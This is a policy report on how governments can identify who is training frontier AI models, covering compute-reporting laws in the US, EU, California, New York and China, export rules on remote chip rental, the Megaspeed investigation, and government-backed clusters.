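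The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster to report "the existence and location of these clusters" and the total computing power of each, as quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute*. A cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre, had links of over 100 gigabits per second and could together reach 10^20 operations per second.

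That definition was ambiguous, as two of the best-known American sites show. Colossus 1 opened with 100,000 chips of the H100's generation, which at 16-bit peak speed add up to 9.9 × 10^19 operations per second, 1% short of the threshold. At 8-bit speed they reach almost twice the threshold, and the order didn't specify which to use. At New Carlisle, each of Amazon's first 16 buildings holds the equivalent of about 43,000 H100s. Amazon would have had to report them if a "single data centre" meant the whole campus, but not if it meant one building.

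In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, proposed a rule to make the reports regular. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, companies would have reported every quarter on training runs above 10^26 operations and on clusters above 10^20 operations per second, including their plans for the next six months. BIS would then have sent follow-up questions. The proposal raised the minimum network speed for a reportable cluster to 300 gigabits per second. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development* (2024) describes the rule as binding on computing providers as well as AI developers, so CoreWeave would have had to report a qualifying cluster even if the company trained no models itself.

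Companies would also have had to confirm when they had nothing to report, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. This matters to investigators because a false statement is easier to pursue than a missing one. The rule would have applied only to what Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* calls "covered U.S. persons".

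The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The public lost little directly, because the reports would have gone to the government. They would have given it a list of large clusters with their locations and computing power. Epoch AI now tries to reconstruct this information from permits and cooling equipment for roughly half of the world's AI compute. For Google's Omaha site, the government would have had the owner's figure instead of an estimate.

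The proposal would also have let officials check owners' reports against developers' reports. An owner's report wouldn't have revealed who was renting the cluster or what for. But if an owner had reported 163,000 H100s in one place and no developer had reported a large run, BIS would have known whom to ask. No law now in force requires both kinds of report. The proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, which the revocation didn't change, so a later president might be able to revive the duty as long as Congress keeps that act in force.

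Since 2024, an EU energy rule has required operators of European data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report each site's power capacity and electricity use to the EU. The EU publishes only aggregated figures, and the rule doesn't require operators to report which customers use a site or whether they train AI models there.

### The European Union's notification

Under the EU's AI Act, a model's "provider" is the company that develops it and puts it on the market, a term that is easy to confuse with "cloud provider". The duties below fall on that company, which this report has so far called the developer.

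Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or the developer learning that it will. A recital to the Act notes that companies allocate compute in advance and can therefore know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold. The reference run would pass 10^25 FLOP on its second day, and anyone who had reserved 163,000 H100s for it would have known this well in advance.

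The Act also requires the developer to keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Under Annex XI, this documentation must include the training compute, the training time and the energy consumed. An official could compare these figures with a power bill or a cloud invoice. The annex doesn't specifically require the cloud provider's name or the data centre's address, though the Commission can request further information.

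The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a developer, including for misleading answers, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Grok 4, the basis for the reference run, came out in July 2025.

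The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. It can designate models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP if it considers them as capable as those above that threshold, so an entry doesn't prove that a model exceeded it.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to any "frontier developer". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines this as a person who has trained or begun training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A "large frontier developer" is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

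Before releasing a model, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with the release date, the supported languages, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and publish a framework explaining how they manage such risks. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. These disclosures need not include the amount of compute, the number of chips, the location of the cluster or the name of the cloud provider.

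The reports can still help an investigator. A company that says SB 53 obliges it to publish one has admitted to training with more than 10^26 operations. Publication alone doesn't show this, because companies published similar documents voluntarily before the law existed, and the act lets them include the required information in a longer document.

California's government learns somewhat more than the public. Large developers must send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. These filings are exempt from public records requests. The state will publish only anonymised information about the incidents, starting in 2027. According to National Law Review, the attorney general will also begin publishing anonymised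 annual reports based on whistleblowers' disclosures.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies most of these definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, shortens the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours.

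New York's law also creates a register. A large developer must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement must give the company's addresses and the names it does business under. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. For a publicly traded company the threshold is 50%, so it will usually have no owners to list.

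Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires the office to publish the names of the companies that file, and sets a penalty of $1,000 for each day that a statement is missing or false. The daily penalty is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue, but the attorney general can separately seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the act's main duties and $3 million for each later one. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

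The list will be the closest thing in the United States to a public register of frontier developers. An investigator who finds a company on it can infer that the company has trained, or started training, a model above 10^26 operations, unless it filed out of caution. The list won't show how many such models each company has trained or is training.

New York could ask for more, such as the amount of compute and the names of cloud providers. The statute requires the disclosure statement to contain "all the information required by the office", and the office can make rules. However, a developer could argue that the office can't ask for anything beyond the statute's own list.

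Illinois may soon be a third relevant state. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) mentions a law there, SB 315, that starts in 2027.

### China's filing rules

In China, reporting duties begin when a company offers a service to the public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and an algorithm filing from services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most chatbots open to the Chinese public. The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes lists of registered services and the companies behind them.

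The measures have no compute threshold. Officials can require a company to explain the source, scale and type of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithms work. The measures don't apply to a company that trains a model but doesn't offer it to the public in mainland China. The lists therefore help show which companies have models on the market, including small companies that fall below every Western threshold. But they don't distinguish a model that took 10^23 operations to train from one that took 10^26, and they can't show that a training run is in progress.

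### Federal law in the United States

In early December 2026, no federal law required developers to report training runs or owners to report clusters. The main federal instrument is President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In it, Trump told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Under the order's terms, nothing in the section on this framework authorises mandatory licensing or permits for new models.

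The order identifies models by what they can do instead of by training compute. The National Security Agency tests a model's hacking ability to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". Participating developers can ask for that decision while a model is under development, so the government may learn of some models before their release. The tests are classified, so the public can't use them to work out which models qualify.

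The framework may be less voluntary than it sounds. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed whether it was truly voluntary among the open questions. Even if companies feel obliged to take part, they would be giving access to models, and under the order they would not be asked where they trained them or on whose chips.

Federal law also hasn't displaced the state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reviews the attempts so far. A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national standard, and in July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal law overrides some state AI rules. None of these is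 a statute. Colorado rewrote its AI law before any court ruled on the suits against it.

Congress could change this. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would have overridden state laws for three years. The resulting FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. But in November Lori Trahan, one of the act's two sponsors, proposed letting stricter state laws stand, and the Democrats take control of the House in January. The act's restriction, as Broadband Breakfast quotes it, concerns obligations on developers, so states might still be able to require reports from cluster owners.

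### Where a training run can slip through

Each of these laws depends at first on the developer's own count of operations. Neither California nor New York requires a company to file the calculation that decides whether it is covered. An outsider who knew that a company had used 32,500 H100s for 90 days couldn't be sure that it had reached 10^26 operations, because that depends on the chips' utilisation. Reaching 10^26 in 90 days would take about 23,000 H100s at the 57% utilisation implied by Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4, but 65,000 at 20%.

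The laws also differ in which compute they count. The recitals to the EU's Act include the compute used to generate artificial training data, while the California and New York definitions don't mention it. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 let developers estimate compute from chips and hours or from the size of the model and its training data, and accept an error of up to 30%. Such differences could decide whether a law covers a model close to the threshold, but they don't matter for the reference run, which is five times the American threshold and 50 times the European one.

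SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether people other than the developer could verify that a model is covered.

The gap is bigger for **models that never reach the market**. The EU's Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and it places its duties on companies that market a model. This is hard to reconcile with the duty to notify the Commission during training, and a developer that intended to keep its model to itself could argue that it had nothing to notify. In California and New York, the transparency report is due only on release. If a large developer completed the reference run and used the model only internally, the public would see the company's general framework and, in New York,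 its name on a list. The states would receive confidential summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use.

A young company could reveal even less. Suppose a laboratory with no revenue spends $700 million of its investors' money on the reference run and doesn't release the model. Unless a parent or other affiliate brings its revenue above $500 million, it is a frontier developer but not a large one. It would not have to publish a framework, submit quarterly summaries or join New York's register, and would have to report only a critical safety incident. New York's act originally set the threshold for large developers at $100 million of spending on compute, which this company would have passed. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the amendment that introduced the revenue test.

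The research exemptions matter less for now, because few universities could spend $140 million on one model, which is about what it costs to rent enough H100s to reach 10^26 operations. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state for their academic research, and it exempts Empire AI, a state-backed research consortium. The EU exempts models developed solely for scientific research. These exemptions will matter more as computing gets cheaper, or if a company can present its work as a university's. New York's definition of a "person" covers only nongovernmental organisations, so a government that trained its own model would have no duty to register.

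**Runs with no single developer** are harder to fit into these definitions. New York's definition of a person includes a "group of persons acting in concert", which could cover the participants in a pool. The state would still have to show that they were acting together, and it is unclear whether the state could add up their revenues. California's act doesn't define "person". Under the EU's Act, whoever puts the finished model on the market under their own name is responsible for it. If a pool doesn't release its model, there may be nobody responsible for it.

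Two companies could also divide the work. Suppose one trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and sells it to another, which trains it for the same amount again. The total is 1.8 × 10^26 operations, well above the threshold in California and New York. But both acts define a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold, and on a literal reading, neither company meets that definition. A court might count the first company's operations toward the second's total, since the definition of a frontier model includes the original training run. The Commission's guidelines address this more directly, generally treating a company that modifies a model as its new developer if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute.

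### Whether compute is the right trigger

Some critics reject compute thresholds altogether. Omaar (2024) objected to them for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, when BIS proposed requiring reports. Their main flaw is that compute is a poor guide to danger, as small biological models and OpenAI's o1 illustrate, and a fixed threshold becomes a worse guide as training gets more efficient. California's legislature conceded part of this in SB 53, where it wrote that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need further laws.

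Defenders of compute thresholds answer that a threshold only has to select the companies that must answer questions. A developer can calculate its compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. Executive Order 14409 instead uses tests that measure an ability that matters, but the government needs access to a working model to run them, and outsiders can't repeat them.

This answer is persuasive for finding out who is training frontier models, because the investigator is looking for very large runs, whether or not the resulting models are dangerous. It is weaker for finding dangerous models. The biological threshold in Executive Order 14110 tried to cover some of these, but 33 H100s would fit in five ordinary eight-chip servers, so the government would have depended almost entirely on developers to come forward.

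The EU's Act combines the two approaches. The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold as technology develops and can designate a model below it on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it doesn't pose systemic risk, but must still notify the Commission, so the Commission learns about the run even if it accepts that argument.

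## Identifying customers who rent across borders

A developer in Shanghai can train a model remotely on chips in Jakarta. If it offers the model only in China, it does not have to report to the European Union, California or New York. The company that owns the chips knows who pays to use them, but that company may be small and based in a country with no rules about AI training. The United States has tried to reach such customers through export controls, because American companies design most of the chips.

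### Why renting escaped export control

US export rules control the movement of goods, software and technical information. Before 2026, sellers already needed a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of countries under an arms embargo, which includes China. A Chinese company couldn't avoid this requirement by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore.

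When a customer rents a chip, however, the chip stays where it is. In January 2009 BIS issued an opinion that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS treated software similarly. A foreigner's use of a program on an American server did not count as an export if they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

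In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion of chip controls, Lennart Heim pointed out that an AI chip, unlike a missile, is useful to people who don't have it, because they can use it from anywhere with a connection. A Chinese developer that couldn't buy an H100 could therefore lawfully rent thousands of them in Malaysia.

### Chinese developers in Jakarta and Osaka

*Remote Access Security Act*, an article by the data centre contractor Introl, mentions more than 2,300 Blackwell chips that Chinese firms rented offshore. The number matches a deal that the Wall Street Journal described in November 2025, in which the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison bought 32 racks of GB200s, with 72 chips in each, for a data centre in Jakarta. The customer was INF Tech, a Shanghai AI company.

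At 40% utilisation, those 2,304 chips could do about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. That is enough to train a model above the EU's threshold, but they would need almost seven years to complete the reference run.

In a larger case, the Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Tencent, one of China's biggest technology companies, had gained the use of most of about 15,000 Blackwell chips in Osaka through Datasection, a Japanese company. All 15,000 chips together could do roughly 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, the amount at which California's reporting law applies.

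In both cases the rental contract named the Chinese customer, but an investigator working from the usual outside evidence would have missed the customer. Chip sales records would have led to an Indonesian or Japanese buyer, and a satellite photograph would have shown an ordinary data centre.

### Attempts to close the gap

In January 2024, Commerce proposed a customer-identification rule that it never finalized. The rule would have required American cloud providers to check their customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. It would have done little about Jakarta or Osaka, because it applied only to American providers and their resellers. A foreign company renting out its own chips would not have had to check its customers.

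A year later, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed the problem through the supply of chips. Known as the AI Diffusion Rule, it set up a worldwide chip licensing system with different terms for different groups of countries, and also controlled exports of some models' parameters. It would have given American officials a say over large chip shipments to countries such as Indonesia. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments.

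The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) contains the most detailed requirement to name customers, although it relaxed export controls by allowing licensed sales to China of certain chips, such as Nvidia's H200. The company receiving the chips must run rigorous know-your-customer (KYC) checks to keep out unauthorised remote users. The applicant must also give the Bureau a list of remote end users that are located, or have an ultimate parent, in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. An independent laboratory must test every shipment to confirm that the chips match the application.

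An official could learn directly from such a list who intends to use a cluster. But an applicant compiles it before the chips arrive, so it can't show what the users went on to do. It also covers only sellers who want a licence for those chips.

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl. The bill would extend export controls to cloud computing, overriding the 2009 and 2014 opinions. The Cloud Security Act would instead rely on voluntary reporting by providers. Large companies that want good relations with the government might report useful information, but a provider that wanted to hide a customer could decline.

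### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS finally acted through an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has been in force since 19 November. Readers searching the text will need the term "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where most documents use "AI". The comment period ends on 19 January 2027, so the details below could change.

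The rule makes the need for a chip licence depend on who will use the data centre the chips go to, without declaring that renting is an export. A company needs a licence to export advanced chips, ship them between foreign countries or transfer them within one if it knows that they are for a data centre that will provide a "significant" amount of computing to a customer from China, Macau or another D:5 country. Under export law, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that something is true, so a seller can't protect itself by ignoring obvious signs.

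"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip speed in American export rules. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this total can be at one data centre or spread across "linked data centers", which are networked to share resources, balance work and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't avoid the rule just by splitting a cluster between two of its own buildings.

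**The headquarters test** depends on where a customer's ultimate parent company is based. A Singapore subsidiary of Tencent counts as Chinese because its ultimate parent is in China. A company that had moved its real headquarters from Beijing to Singapore might not count, even if its staff and founders were the same. However, BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to investigate whether people in the listed countries own or control a customer, directly or indirectly, so such a move should at least raise questions.

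The duty continues after the sale. If a data centre buys chips to serve European customers and later starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold, its owner or operator may need a licence, even if they had no part in the original export. BIS reviews applications case by case and can approve the arrangement.

Data centres that were already serving such customers before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions". This threat should matter to a provider that wants to buy the next generation of Nvidia chips, but less to one that already has all the chips it needs.

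Under the second part of the rule, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in five countries where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule also restores earlier licence requirements for other groups of countries, including the Gulf states that are building large government-backed clusters. Japan isn't one of the five, so the first part of the rule would apply to a site like Osaka's.

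One of the two main exceptions to the licence requirement for the five countries covers chips going to companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent, as long as the exporter reports the transactions. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). They should give BIS a regular record of chips arriving at American companies' sites in those countries, but not of the customers who rent the chips.

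The other exception is for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for an online shop. It could be difficult to police, because a provider normally can't see the customer's code. Recommender systems need training too, so a detector that only recognises training wouldn't show whether a customer qualified.

Chips inside the United States also appear to fall outside the rule, although Stan describes it as applying to data centres anywhere. When a Chinese customer rents a machine in Virginia, no chip is exported or transferred within a foreign country. The *Weekly* edition of Chip Briefing, a newsletter on chip policy, says Chinese entities have quietly run AI work on American cloud infrastructure, using chips they couldn't buy. Closing that route would probably take the Remote Access Security Act or a similar law.

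### What 12,000,000 TPP can do

A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic:

989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832 TPP

The chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, but the bit length is half, so its TPP is the same. TPP thus avoids the ambiguity about precision in Executive Order 14110's cluster threshold.

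The number of H100s needed to reach the new threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

Running at 40% utilisation for 90 days, they could perform:

758 × 989.5 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is less than a quarter of the EU's 10^25 threshold. The chips would need more than a year to reach the threshold and about 53 years to complete the reference run. With November 2026 hardware, an even smaller cluster reaches the limit. It would have about 300 GB200s, fit in four or five racks, draw roughly 0.6 megawatts and be too small to pick out in a satellite photograph.

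The limit is so low that a Chinese developer couldn't easily assemble a frontier cluster from pieces that each stay below it. The reference run would need more than 200 data centres with just under 758 H100s each. The Jakarta cluster is nearly eight times the limit, and Osaka's 15,000 chips are equivalent to more than 40 times the limit.

The same low limit will cover many customers who have nothing to do with frontier AI. Renting 758 H100s for 90 days costs about $3.3 million at $2 per GPU-hour, and a Chinese car maker or bank could easily spend that much. BIS will therefore learn from a licence application that a customer is using a moderately large amount of compute, but will need other information to decide whether the customer could be training a leading model.

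Two questions about how to count chips toward the threshold remain open to argument. The first is whether to add together the chips of unrelated Chinese customers at the same site. Wiley describes the threshold as applying to computing for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". If the total covers all such customers, a provider with 20 small Chinese tenants could need a licence even though none of them could train a notable model. The second is whether two competing providers become "linked" when a customer they share connects the chips it rents from each over the internet. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be key subjects for comments.

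### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company and Nvidia partner, was under investigation long before the new rule. The table lists what the authorities and the company have said publicly. The American dates up to June 2025 come from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments (2026). The account of Singapore's inquiry begins with the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026).

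| Date | Event | Who stated it |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation after noticing signs that someone may be diverting chips | US government |
| February 2025 | Singapore's police and customs begin investigating possible false declarations about server purchases | Singapore's government |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | US government |
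| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; American agents and Singaporean officers inspect the company and interview its chief executive, Alice Huang | US government |
| 30 August 2025 | Huang leaves the company | Megaspeed |
| 12 November 2026 | Singapore announces that police found insufficient evidence of offences by Huang, but has barred her from returning | Singapore's government |
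| 23 November 2026 | Commerce adds Megaspeed to its trade blacklist | US government |

The Justice Department took over after the June 2025 inspection and is running a criminal investigation. As of 1 December 2026, no charges or court filings were public, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) adds that police warned Huang for knowingly giving them inaccurate information that played down her role. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, and it has started an internal inquiry, according to Associated Press' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026).

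The central accusation, that Megaspeed diverted advanced chips to China, remains unproven, as does the alleged scale. According to a headline in The Information, Huang's connections made possible more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China, but neither government has published a figure. Several newspapers have also reported that American officials suspected Huang of spying for China. Beijing denies this, Reuters couldn't verify it, and Singapore says its own investigation of her wasn't about espionage. An investigator couldn't learn from any of these reports who trained which models.

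The chips may have been shipped to China or kept in Southeast Asia for Chinese customers to use online. Shipping them to China without a licence would have broken American export rules, while renting them to Chinese customers would generally have been legal before 19 November 2026. An inspector can check whether the chips were shipped by comparing the machines in the building with the sales records, but needs the customer accounts to check whether they were rented.

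*Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (Tan, 2026) reports that Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, imports its own servers and AI chips and runs them in rented data centres. The landlord owns the building and perhaps pays the electricity bill, Speedmatrix controls the chips, and the end user may be a third company. Malaysian officials visited these sites as part of routine checks, but the trade ministry denied that the visits had cleared Megaspeed and said it was still looking for illegal re-exports.

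The governments also had trouble combining their evidence. Singapore could question Megaspeed's managers, but many of the sales records were in the United States. Singapore asked for information about Supermicro, an American server maker, in 2025 and had received only limited help by November 2026, according to Koh (2026), in *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police*. The police gave that lack of information as one reason for finding insufficient evidence.

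### Whether the new rule will expose the customers

Supporters see the rule mainly as a way to keep computing power from China. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule closes a gap China had exploited for years. For identifying developers, its side effects may matter more. The rule gives a data centre in Jakarta or Osaka a commercial reason to find out who ultimately owns its customers, because its future supply of chips depends on the answer. The 2024 proposal would have required only American providers and their resellers to find this out.

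BIS will also receive licence applications that link particular chips and data centres to Chinese customers. These would be better evidence about cross-border rental than any government or research group has had. The public won't see most of them, because American law keeps export licence applications confidential.

Enforcement is the weakest part. BIS took about two years to investigate and blacklist Megaspeed, a single firm that its agents had visited. The new threshold could bring in many far smaller customers. BIS must also enforce a rule it didn't draft. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the text.

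American agents can't enter a foreign data centre on their own authority. Singapore cooperated with the June 2025 inspection, but its Ministry of Home Affairs says it doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. It does act when a company breaks Singaporean law, for example by making false declarations. The US Commerce Department has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. The threat may persuade governments to help, but it could also make them less willing to share what they know about companies important to their economies.

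Providers stand to lose business, and some customers may move. A Chinese developer couldn't escape the rule by switching to another foreign provider with Nvidia chips, because the rule applies to those chips wherever they are. It would have to use chips outside American jurisdiction, such as Huawei's, which for now may be slower or scarcer. If it did so inside China, American officials would lose the invoices, usage records and due diligence files that an overseas provider would have kept.

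The rule also gives customers a new reason to lie about who they are. The Jakarta and Osaka deals were lawful when journalists described them, so a Chinese tenant had less to lose by renting under its own name. Now a developer that expects BIS to refuse a licence could rent through a front company with a Malaysian director and no visible Chinese parent. Providers' records would then show fewer Chinese customers but be less accurate.

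The rule should give the American government a clearer view of Chinese companies that rent openly and of providers that want to keep buying American chips. It will do much less to expose customers willing to hide their ownership, and it isn't designed to identify developers from other countries. A British or Emirati company could rent the reference run's 163,000 H100s in Japan, and the headquarters test wouldn't apply.

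Outsiders can still learn something from how companies respond. Comments on the rule will be public except for confidential passages, and a provider that objects to the threshold may have to explain how much of its business the threshold would affect. Around the 17 February deadline, investigators can look for Southeast Asian providers that suddenly lose a major customer, or for new tenants with little history that take over the same number of chips.

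## Clusters owned or sponsored by governments

The November 2026 rule targets Chinese customers of private data centres. It hardly applies to governments that build or subsidise AI data centres, or back a national company that builds them. A government that has put money or land into a cluster can usually find out who is using it, but that government may be training models there itself or own a stake in the company training them.

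Public bodies own research machines such as Isambard-AI in Bristol and JUPITER in Germany. India subsidises the use of chips in private data centres, and the European Union plans to support much larger private sites. Gulf governments support companies they want to lead the industry, mainly G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Both work with American partners. The table shows how long the reference run would take if it were the only job at each site, with 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation.

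| Site | Owner | Operator | Chips | Time for the reference run | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, UK | University of Bristol, with government money | The university | 5,448 Nvidia GH200s | 7 years | Running |
| JUPITER, Germany | EuroHPC (the EU's supercomputing body) and German funders | Jülich research centre | About 24,000 Nvidia GH200s | 20 months | Running |
| EU AI gigafactories | Private groups, with public money | The same groups | About 100,000 each | 2–5 months | Planned |
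| IndiaAI Mission | Private cloud companies | The same companies | Tens of thousands, mostly Nvidia | Spread over many sites | Running |
| Stargate UAE, first phase | G42 | OpenAI and Oracle | Nvidia GB300s, 200 MW | 2–3 months | Buildings complete |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | The state's Public Investment Fund | Humain | Up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s approved | 5–6 months | Expanding |

The gigafactory range depends on whether the chips are closer to the H100 or the GB200. The range for Stargate UAE depends on whether its 200 megawatts include cooling. Both Gulf figures treat a GB300 as equal to a GB200.

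### Research machines and their published users

Research machines are the easiest of these sites to investigate. Scientists apply for computing time, reviewers judge the applications, and EuroHPC publishes the winning projects. The size of an award limits what a project can train, just as a cloud bill does. The GH200 has the same 16-bit peak speed as the H100, so a project on JUPITER would need about 7 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. That is about 3% of the machine's yearly capacity, so an award that large would stand out on a public list.

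The operator's scheduling software records who ran each job and on how many chips. The host government funds the machine and can ask for those records. American officials can learn from Nvidia who bought the chips, but they have no routine way to see the jobs. Neither operator is an American company, and Britain and Germany are close allies that face few restrictions on buying chips.

The public lists leave out some users. The UK government has promised priority access to the national AI machines to its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. EuroHPC can also sell some computing time to companies, which have no research award to announce.

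Far less is public about the use of defence machines. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has about 44,000 AMD chips, each roughly as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. A public ranking of supercomputers lists its size, but the laboratory uses it mainly for nuclear weapons work and keeps its jobs secret. El Capitan could complete the reference run in about 11 months, or half that with 8-bit arithmetic, without a project name appearing on any list. The same run would take about ten months on JUPITER with 8-bit arithmetic, and nearly all its other users would notice because they would be turned away.

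### Private sites with public money

Under the IndiaAI Mission, the Indian government pays part of the price when approved users rent chips from private cloud companies. *Sorting for Sovereignty* (10fconsortium) describes tens of thousands of subsidised chips and start-ups that the state has selected to build Indian models. The best-known is Sarvam AI, which the government awarded 4,096 H100s for six months in 2025. At 40% utilisation, those chips could do about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, which is above the European threshold but a quarter of the American one.

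An investigator can work this out from a government announcement. If Sarvam had rented the same chips with its own money, the best record would have been in its provider's private files. But Sarvam could have more compute than the award provides, since it can rent more elsewhere. The government also has no invoices to check for the provider's unsubsidised customers.

The EU's gigafactories will raise the same problem on a larger scale. In 2025 the European Commission planned up to five sites with around 100,000 chips each, and by that June it had received 76 expressions of interest. Private investors would pay most of the cost. The public funders will know who receives the share of computing time they have paid for, but the owners will sell the rest commercially, and no EU law requires the owners to publish those customers' names. The EU could make access to usage records a condition of its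 funding, which would be easier to negotiate before the sites open.

### G42, Humain and their customers

G42 is an Abu Dhabi technology group. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother (Semafor, *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*, 2025). If G42 knows who is using a cluster, the Emirati government can very probably find out too.

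The company is building Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster within a planned 5-gigawatt campus, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported in December 2026 that the first phase, two buildings with 200 megawatts of capacity, was complete. The buildings could hold roughly 70,000 to 95,000 GB200-type chips. The report doesn't establish how much of this capacity is running, because a completed building may still lack some of its chips.

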